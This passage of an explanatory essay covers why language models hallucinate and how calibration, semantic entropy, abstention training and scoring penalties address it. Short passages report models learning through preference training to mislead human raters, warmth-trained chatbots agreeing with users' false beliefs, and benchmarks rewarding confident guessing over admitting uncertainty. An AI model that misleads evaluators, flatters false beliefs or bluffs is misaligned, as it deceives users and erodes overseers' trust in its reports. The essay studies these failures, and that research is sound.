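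*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, whose answers don't depend on the model. The problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of the correct answers to those cases would solve the problem, so the model must make infinitely many. But the theorem allows only two outputs, 1 for "halts" and 0 for "doesn't halt", so a model can't answer "I don't know".

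Their other argument for infinitely many errors, a version of Xu and colleagues' construction, contains a slip. It is supposed to return to each model infinitely often, but it picks the model using the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model comes up only once. Xu and colleagues' own proof doesn't have this problem.

Even infinitely many errors may hardly matter in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. If half of all questions asked were one character long, a quarter two characters, an eighth three and so on, the infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters would make up only about one in a million of those asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the ground truth,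 enough correct training examples can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero.

Suzuki and colleagues assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones and that every training answer is acceptable. Their method memorises the examples and returns an empty string for anything else. It would need an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They acknowledge that it isn't a practical remedy, but it shows that diagonal arguments can't explain why actual models hallucinate as often as they do, so the cause must be the data or the training method.

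Kalai and colleagues reply more simply that a model can abstain. They describe a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, including the chemical symbol for gold. It answers what it can and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In Xu and colleagues' formal world, "I don't know" would count as an error whenever the ground truth was something else. But they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models with access to outside knowledge. They maintain, correctly, that a model that answers even some unseen questions will be wrong in some formal world, but this claim is much weaker than their title suggests.

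*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what a program gives up by abstaining on yes-or-no questions. In a formal system of arithmetic that is consistent and rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements can be proved, some can be disproved, and some can be neither. No program can say "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every disprovable one, and abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would form a computable set that contains every provable statement and no disprovable one, and logicians showed long ago that no such set exists. A program that always gives one of these three responses and is never wrong must therefore sometimes abstain on questions that the system does settle.

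This is a limit on the worst case, and Imamura doesn't use it to estimate how often real models go wrong. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a procedure can decide whether any statement is true, so a program could in principle answer every question correctly. The meanings of English phrases in a dictionary are easier still, because a finite list can hold them all, so no theorem here rules out a model that always explains "throwing up" correctly.

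## How sure a model is, and how sure it sounds

A model can say "I don't know" at the right moments only if it has an internal signal that separates its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. People call this signal confidence, but they also use the word for the probability the model assigns to its words, the probability that the answer is true, and the assured tone of the reply.

A language model gives each token a probability, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these. If a reply has ten tokens and each has an 80% chance, the reply has a chance of about 11%. Most of that uncertainty may be about phrasing, because the probability is split among correct answers such as "Throwing up means vomiting", "To throw up is to vomit" and "It's another way of saying being sick".

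A user cares about the probability that the answer is true, which can't be read from any single token. Researchers have to estimate it, either by setting up the question so that differences in wording don't affect the result or by comparing many answers.

The tone of an answer doesn't reliably show how probable the model found it. "Throwing up means throwing the ball higher" sounds as sure as the correct definition. A model can write "definitely" or "I think", but those are tokens too, and it learned where to put them from text and from post-training. Even when the wrong definition had only a 6% chance of being sampled and another answer was more probable, the finished sentence shows no doubt.

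### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and the same holds for every other probability.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions. We sort its answers by the probability it gave each one and cut the list into ten groups of 100. If the model's average probability in the top group was 95% and it got 90 of those answers right, the gap for that group is 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of the ten gaps, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

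A model can have zero calibration error and still give useless probabilities. If it always gives 25% to each option on four-option questions, it is right a quarter of the time, which matches its probabilities. But those probabilities don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. So researchers usually report a second number, the AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities do this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

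The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A model that gives every statement a 50% probability scores 0.25. Giving a statement 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Good calibration doesn't prevent false answers either, as the birthday example showed. Calibration would help there only if someone checked the probability the model gave the date, 1/365, before believing the answer.

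### What the early models knew about themselves

In the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used questions with lettered options so that a model's probability for an answer wouldn't be split among different wordings of it. If a question asks who the first US president was and lists George Washington as option B, the whole answer is the single token "B", rather than "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president".

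In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on questions about a wide range of subjects, including a set built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration noticeably worse, even though the questions required the same facts.

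Most questions to a chatbot don't come with lettered options, so Kadavath and colleagues also tried a two-step method. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then presents that answer and asks whether it is true or false, and the probability the model assigns to "True", called P(True), serves as the estimate. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, although models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved the estimate considerably.

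P(True) should catch some false replies about throwing up better than others. If the model sampled "throwing the ball higher" by chance but still favours "vomiting", it should give "True" a low probability when it reads the finished reply. But if the model consistently misreads the phrase, it will probably misread it again when it evaluates its own reply.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, the chance that the model would answer correctly. They call this chance P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the output still separated many of the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't in arithmetic, code and story completion, but its percentages were badly off. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document.

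P(IK) seems to reflect some self-knowledge, mixed with a good deal of general knowledge about which questions are hard. To check whether it measures only how hard a question is for anybody, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, though the difference was small.

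### After post-training

These results are mostly for pretrained models, but the models people chat with have had further training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured calibration on part of a large multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, grew from 0.007 to 0.074, or from under one percentage point to more than seven.

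A plausible reason is that the logarithmic penalty in pretraining is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, while a reward for whole answers favours always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and a right answer earns one point. Always giving the first answer earns 0.6 points on average, while giving the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time earns 0.52. Training on that reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer from 60% towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

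If that is what happens, the damage should be partly reversible, and Kadavath and colleagues found that it was. Their post-trained models looked miscalibrated at first, but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a single adjustment to the temperature. A temperature of 2.5, for instance, turns 97% against 3% into about 80% against 20%, without changing the order of the options. In those tests, then, post-training had mostly made the model's probabilities too extreme.

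Ordinary users never see these probabilities, so later researchers have often asked models to state their confidence as a percentage in their answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard academic questions from early 2025, did this with the leading models of the time. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 got fewer than one question in ten right, and their calibration errors were above 70% (on a version of the measure that squares the gaps before averaging, so that large ones weigh more). These errors are very large, but the test exaggerates the problem because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had already failed. A model that is right on 80% of ordinary questions, and states 80% confidence, will look far more overconfident than it usually is on a set chosen for its mistakes.

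These two results show that whether a model is calibrated depends on which probability you measure, whether you measure it before or after post-training, and which questions you ask. Neither result is a good estimate of how well calibrated a late-2026 model is.

### Asking ten times

Another way to measure a model's doubt is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see whether its answers agree. Counting identical sentences would be misleading, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) count distinct meanings instead.

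1. Sample several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes that judgement, and it compares each new answer with the first one in every existing group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread among them.

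The formula is

SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*)

where P(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all the meanings that turned up. The full version adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal those probabilities, uses the share of the answers in each group, and it performs about as well. With natural logarithms the result is in units called nats.

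Suppose a model answers the throwing question ten times. In nine answers, "throwing up" means vomiting, and in one it means throwing the ball higher. The entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats.

| Ten answers about "throwing up" | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ten say vomiting | 0 |
| Nine say vomiting, one says throwing higher | 0.33 |
| Five say vomiting, five say throwing higher | 0.69 |
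| Ten answers with ten different meanings | 2.30 |
| Ten say throwing higher | 0 |

If the nine correct answers were all worded differently, the entropy over distinct sentences would be 2.30 nats, the same as for ten answers with unrelated meanings. Grouping the answers by meaning lowers it to 0.33 nats.

The last row of the table shows the method's main limit. A model that is wrong in the same way every time scores zero, like one that is always right. The score also doesn't show which group of answers is correct, because nine answers about throwing higher and one about vomiting would give 0.33 as well.

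Rare slips are easy to miss. If the model starts on a wrong answer in 6% of its replies, ten samples will all be correct about 54% of the time, and the score will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues also apply the same 90% cut-off as the looser GPT-3 setting, so with the earlier figures the slip would never appear, however many samples they took.

The method is good at catching guesses. Farquhar and colleagues call its target confabulation, meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* notes that researchers also call this failure fabrication when it occurs in short answers.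 DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday fit this description. Their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, from trivia to biology to school arithmetic. They withheld the passages that normally accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. Across the thirty combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that, given one right answer and one wrong one, it ranked the wrong one as more doubtful 79% of the time. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a small classifier trained on the models' internal activity 0.687.

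The comparison counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, which the method can't detect, so it probably scores above 0.790 on the arbitrary errors it was built to detect. The models tested were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old. P(True) seemed to improve as the models got larger, so its disadvantage may well have shrunk since.

Grouping answers by meaning takes judgement, which can be wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. The extra precision didn't matter here, though it might to a historian.

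A long answer is harder still to check, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims. They had a model write questions that each claim could answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures, this detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. All of this requires many extra runs of the model, so a chatbot with millions of users is unlikely to do it for every sentence.

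### An unclear question or a missing fact

If ten sampled answers split five-five between two meanings of "throwing up", their semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as for a five-five split between two dates for someone's birthday. The causes differ, because the model has learned both meanings of the phrase and doesn't consistently use one, but it hasn't learned the person's birthday.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, try to separate doubt that comes from the question from doubt that comes from the model. "Who played Spiderman?" has several right answers, depending on the film. More knowledge wouldn't tell the model which film the user means, so the best response is to ask. They argue that a spread of answers is evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge only after an unclear question has been ruled out.

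One method tests whether a question is ambiguous by having a language model rewrite it twenty times and turning each version into a vector. If the question is clear, the rewrites should mean much the same and their vectors should point in similar directions, whereas rewrites of an ambiguous question should reflect different readings. The method measures the spread by the volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors of length one, the squared volume is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. Two close paraphrases with a cosine of 0.98 give about 0.04, and two looser ones with a cosine of 0.5 give 0.75. The full measure reduces the vectors' dimensions, then takes the logarithm of the same quantity for many vectors.

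Applying the same calculation to sampled answers instead of rewritten questions measures the model's own uncertainty. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both tasks. They also found that asking a model whether a question is ambiguous works poorly, even with a strong model such as ChatGPT.

In the throwing example, the two measurements together could help distinguish an ambiguous question from a problem in the model. "What happened when he threw up the ball?" should produce some rewrites about a toss and others about a sick dog, and a good assistant would ask which was meant. "What is the difference between throwing a ball and throwing up?" is hardly ambiguous to a fluent speaker. If its rewrites all meant the same thing but the answers differed, the problem would be in the model.

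None of this helps with a model that misreads the phrase every time. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude confident errors, and Farquhar and colleagues say that such errors have different causes and need separate treatment. This matters more for sense errors than for fabrication. An invented date tends to change between attempts because nothing in the model strongly favours one date. But a misreading has a cause in the prompt, such as the word "ball", and the prompt is identical in all ten attempts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the prompt as an extension of their method. Swapping "a ball" for "a party", as before, could expose a disagreement even if each version of the question scores zero.

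### Names that switch off a refusal

The methods so far use only a model's answers and probabilities. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal activity of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described part of the mechanism that determines whether it answers at all. Their report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traces how features, which are patterns in that activity, strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer.

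The model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active and, unless suppressed, leads to a reply that the model doesn't have enough information. Familiar names activate other features that suppress this group. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

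The researchers then kept the question about Michael Batkin but artificially turned on the features for a known answer. The model stopped declining and said, fairly consistently, that he plays chess. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing the refusal was enough to produce a fabrication without any change to the question or new information about Batkin.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper by other people. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal to answer, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

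This is the clearest account so far of how a fabrication can start, but it covers one older model and a handful of prompts. The group said its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Nobody seems to have shown anything comparable for word senses. The closest work is on idioms. Oh and colleagues copied internal activity from one sentence to another and shifted the model between figurative and literal readings, both of which it already had. They weren't looking for a signal that marks a phrase as known or unknown, or for a default refusal that such a signal could switch off.

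A mechanism for declining to answer might not help here. "Throw up" is about as familiar as Michael Jordan, so nothing would prompt a model that misread it to decline. A rare regional idiom is more worrying. An unknown surname at least looks unfamiliar, but an idiom is usually made of ordinary words, and a model might recognise each of them without having learned what they mean together. That would resemble the Karpathy error. This is a guess, but researchers could test it with the same tools.

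### The assured tone

Readers see none of this. They have the words on the screen and, mostly, the style in which the chatbot wrote them.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that the university's communication scientists found that users rated a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This suggests that good style can make up for wrong content. Accuracy may still matter, because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, and users might have rated a fluent and correct one higher than either.

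McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia found a similar effect. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". The researchers suggest that people normally suspect machines of lacking human intuition and judgement, and that a friendly conversation weakens this suspicion. The experiment involved 477 adults and concerned false health advice, according to the Russian online newspaper *Век*.

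People may also become more confident when an AI gives them wrong advice. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who had wrong advice from an AI answered correctly a third as often, but were more than twice as confident that they were right.

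Hardly anyone remembers the colour of those shirts, so relying on advice was reasonable, and the experiment probably shows the effect near its strongest. Few fluent English speakers would believe a chatbot that said throwing up means throwing a ball higher, whatever tone it used. Someone learning English might, and a fluent speaker might believe a wrong explanation of an unfamiliar idiom, because the people most likely to need an answer are the least able to tell that it is wrong.

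Training a model to sound pleasant can also make it more persuasive and less accurate at the same time. The University of Oxford (2026) reported that when researchers trained chatbots to sound warmer, the warm versions made between 10 and 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and the loss of accuracy was greatest when users said they were sad. Lujain Ibrahim, one of the researchers, compared the effect to the difficulty people have in being very friendly while telling someone a hard truth.

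An assistant could in principle match its tone to its probabilities, writing "probably" for answers that turn out right about 70% of the time and "certainly" only for those that almost always do. Readers could then judge from the wording how much to trust each answer. If the assistant sounds equally sure of everything, they have to check its answers elsewhere, which helps to some extent. In the health-advice experiment, participants who used a verification tool became more sceptical of the false claims, but only about half used it.

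## Training models to answer correctly or say they do not know

A model may have a good internal signal of doubt and still guess, because training can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then never scores lower than abstaining, which always earns zero. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average, and even a random date for an unknown birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

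Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy on a test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know." They imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. If both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions, and B guesses right on six of the other 30, then B scores 76 and A scores 70, even though B gives 24 false answers and A gives none.

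### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to attach a confidence threshold, *t*, to each question and print it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score for a guess is above zero exactly when *p*, its chance of being right, is above the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper mistakenly prints 2. A guess with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3, or −1.4 points, so the model does better to abstain.

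| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a 40% guess | Average score of an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have also used penalties, mostly in specialised tests and without telling the model how large the penalty is. Under that approach, a cautious model scores higher when the penalty is heavy and a bold one when it is light, so nobody can say which is better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state how confident the model should be before it answers. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough, which they call behavioural calibration. An examiner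 can check this by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for percentages.

They also want the rule in the mainstream tests, because another hallucination benchmark would do little while the others reward guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks, in areas including science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, as "I don't know" probably would. Several of the ten use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a long wrong answer as right, and this slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

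### Objections to the penalty

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. The Radboud finding that people rated a fluent, wrong chatbot as highly as a curt, correct one gives his argument some support. But the scoring rule doesn't require a model to decline that often. On everyday questions, most of a good model's answers would pass a threshold of 0.75, and a company could set a lower threshold for film trivia than for drug doses.

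A penalty also makes less sense where a failed attempt does little harm. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other settings, such as writing new features for a program. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, a test of software repair, but a programmer who can run the code and see it fail might prefer an attempt to no answer.

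Some answers don't fit into "right", "wrong" or "I don't know". A biography can contain forty true claims and one false one, and "sometime in autumn" is a better answer about Adam Kalai's birthday than a wrong date or no answer. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but defend their three categories as an improvement on just "right" and "wrong".

Their case is weaker on whether benchmarks cause models to guess. The survey shows that popular benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the models' guessing results from this. Laboratories can penalise false answers in training however the public leaderboards score them, so the benchmarks matter only to the extent that laboratories tune their models to score well on them. They probably do this a good deal, since they advertise the scores so prominently.

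The rule also doesn't prevent confident misreadings. If a model assigns 90% probability to the wrong meaning of "throwing up", its answer clears a 75% threshold. Kalai and colleagues exclude from their theory a related case in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the user had in mind.

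### Larger models and more text

A model can also give fewer false answers by knowing more. A larger network can store more facts, and a larger body of training text contains more of them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around ten thousand.

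Increasing a model's size alone can make its answers less truthful where the web is wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the misconceptions better. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. These models had little or no post-training, which has since removed many errors of this kind.

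Models have recently improved quickly at answering questions about obscure facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that models answer without searching the web. The best accuracy at its launch in November 2025 was 39%. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79%, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy. Developers don't publish enough about these models to show how much of the gain came from model size, training text or later training.

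A stronger model should also make fewer sense errors because it uses context better, as GPT-4 did on the two-word phrases. Larger models and better pretraining are therefore among the few remedies for both kinds of failure.

### Example answers and human preferences

Post-training usually starts with example answers. People, or other models, write good replies to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict them with the same token-by-token penalty as in pretraining. The next stage uses preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. In the standard version, the predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

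1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

where *r* is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it writes replies with higher scores.

OpenAI's 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave separate results for the two stages of training. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the user supplied, GPT-3 made something up in about 41% of its outputs. Training on example answers cut that to about 8%, but adding preference rewards raised it to about 17%. On TruthfulQA, example answers made almost no difference, while preference rewards roughly doubled the share of truthful and informative answers.

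A likely explanation is that raters judge answers by what they can easily notice. They can recognise a conspiracy theory, but an invented detail in a summary looks thorough unless they check the source. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers about long passages. After preference training, the model was no better at the task, but people accepted its wrong answers more often.

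Preference training seems to work better against mistakes about a phrase's meaning than against made-up facts, at least for familiar phrases, because raters can spot those mistakes more easily. Any fluent rater can see that "throwing the ball higher" is wrong, but hardly any would recognize a made-up title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. The advantage disappears for regional idioms that the raters don't know.

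### Teaching a model facts it lacks

Training a model on example answers can lead it to make things up, even when the answers are all true. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained how this might happen. Suppose an example gives someone's correct birthday, but the model never learned that birthday in pretraining. The example then shows a confident date in reply to a question the model can't answer. Enough examples like that could teach it to produce a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

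Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 many simple factual questions, several times each and with different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it, and sorted the known facts into three grades by how reliably it did. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

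The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, it mostly fitted the known examples, and its accuracy on other questions rose. Later, as it fitted the unknown ones, it began to get questions wrong about facts it had previously recalled correctly. In a linear fit to the results, learning a full set of known examples added about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while learning an equally large set of unknown ones removed about 8. Stopping training early avoided most of this drop in accuracy.

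Training only on the facts the model knew best gave worse results than also including facts it got right some of the time. Training on these half-known facts seems to teach the model to recall what it has stored.

Later work has mostly supported the finding. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers were specific facts, the model invents specific facts, and if they were "I don't know", it gives that answer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reported that training a model on text more factual than its own output could make it less factual, because the text contained things the model had never learned. For prompts that ask for facts, the researchers used the model's own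 answers as training examples instead.

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, mostly on short questions or biographies, so the effect could be considerably larger or smaller in a current model. The practical warning still seems sound. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on a glossary of regional slang, it may fix the chatbot's errors about what those phrases mean, but training for too long may make the chatbot more likely to invent meanings for slang outside the glossary.

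### Rewards for accuracy

Raters' preferences reward accuracy only indirectly, so researchers have tried to reward it directly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several biographies of the same person. A program split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers labeled the biography with the larger share of true claims as the preferred one, then trained the model as they would with human preferences. Another version used the model's consistency across repeated answers, instead of Wikipedia, to estimate whether claims were true. Compared with the chat version of Llama 2 of the same size (seven billion parameters), the method cut the factual error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions.

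A model can raise its share of true claims by saying less. A biography with nine true claims out of ten scores 90%, while one that says only "She was a scientist" scores 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding factual precision alone produced less detailed or less relevant answers, so they also rewarded detail and relevance. Their model's hallucination rate, measured as the share of claims in long answers that evidence didn't support, fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six benchmarks, while the amount of detail rose by 23%.

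Accuracy rewards penalise a wrong definition of "throwing up", so in principle they can also correct errors about what a phrase means. But this requires training questions with phrases the model misreads, and most question sets cover people, places and medical facts. Learning to get more birthdays right, or to leave out the doubtful ones, gives a model no practice at choosing between two meanings.

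### Training a model to abstain

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to put "I don't know" in its training examples, but the right examples depend on what the model already knows. It should learn to say "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday only if it never learned the date. Researchers therefore question the model first and change the answers to "I don't know" only for the questions it fails to answer correctly.

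Gekhman and colleagues tried this by taking a training set of half known and half unknown facts and replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained on the new set answered about 59% of the questions and got about 62% of those right. Over all the questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, because the model declined some questions it could have answered correctly, but wrong answers fell much more, from 57% to about 22%. The new model scores lower if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the score rises from −14 to +14 on a scale from −100 to 100.

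Reinforcement learning can apply a penalty for wrong answers during training. In a common form, the training program samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, and it answers with three different dates and one "I don't know". If only a correct date earns a point and all three dates are wrong, every answer scores 0 and nothing changes. If one date happens to be right, it scores 1 and the average is 0.25, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely. If wrong answers score −1 and "I don't know" still scores 0, three wrong dates and one "I don't know" average −0.75, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely.

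In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying they did not know, and −1 for a wrong answer. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with training on right-or-wrong rewards. A reward of −1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, in which the model always answers but also states how confident it is. The reward is the answer's score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.16 when the model states 40% and −0.09 when it states 90%. Because overstating confidence lowers the reward, the model is trained to state low confidence when it is guessing, which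 warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on safety and performance released with the model in August 2025, shows how large the effect can be in a commercial product. Models were tested without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and it abstained on 1%. The smaller reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and it abstained on 52%. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right but gave about a third as many wrong answers.

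Training a model to say it doesn't know only helps with fabrication. "I don't know" is a poor answer to the throwing question, because any large model has learned what throwing up means. When a phrase is ambiguous, the model should ask which meaning the user intended. Examples and rewards can teach this too, but only if the grader counts asking as a good answer, and most benchmarks don't.

### Reasoning before the answer

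Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This is the post-training method most directly relevant to sense errors, because a model can work out what "throwing up" means before it compares the phrase with anything. Reasoning also helps a model recall a fact that it has but would otherwise miss, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the pairs of similar scientists. However, it can't supply a birthday that was never in the training text.

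Reasoning can even make fabrication more common, depending on how the model learned to reason. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 compared that reasoning model with the earlier o1 on questions about people. o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 declined to answer 37% of them and o3 only 8%. o3 therefore scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, o1 scores 31 per 100 questions and o3 scores 26.

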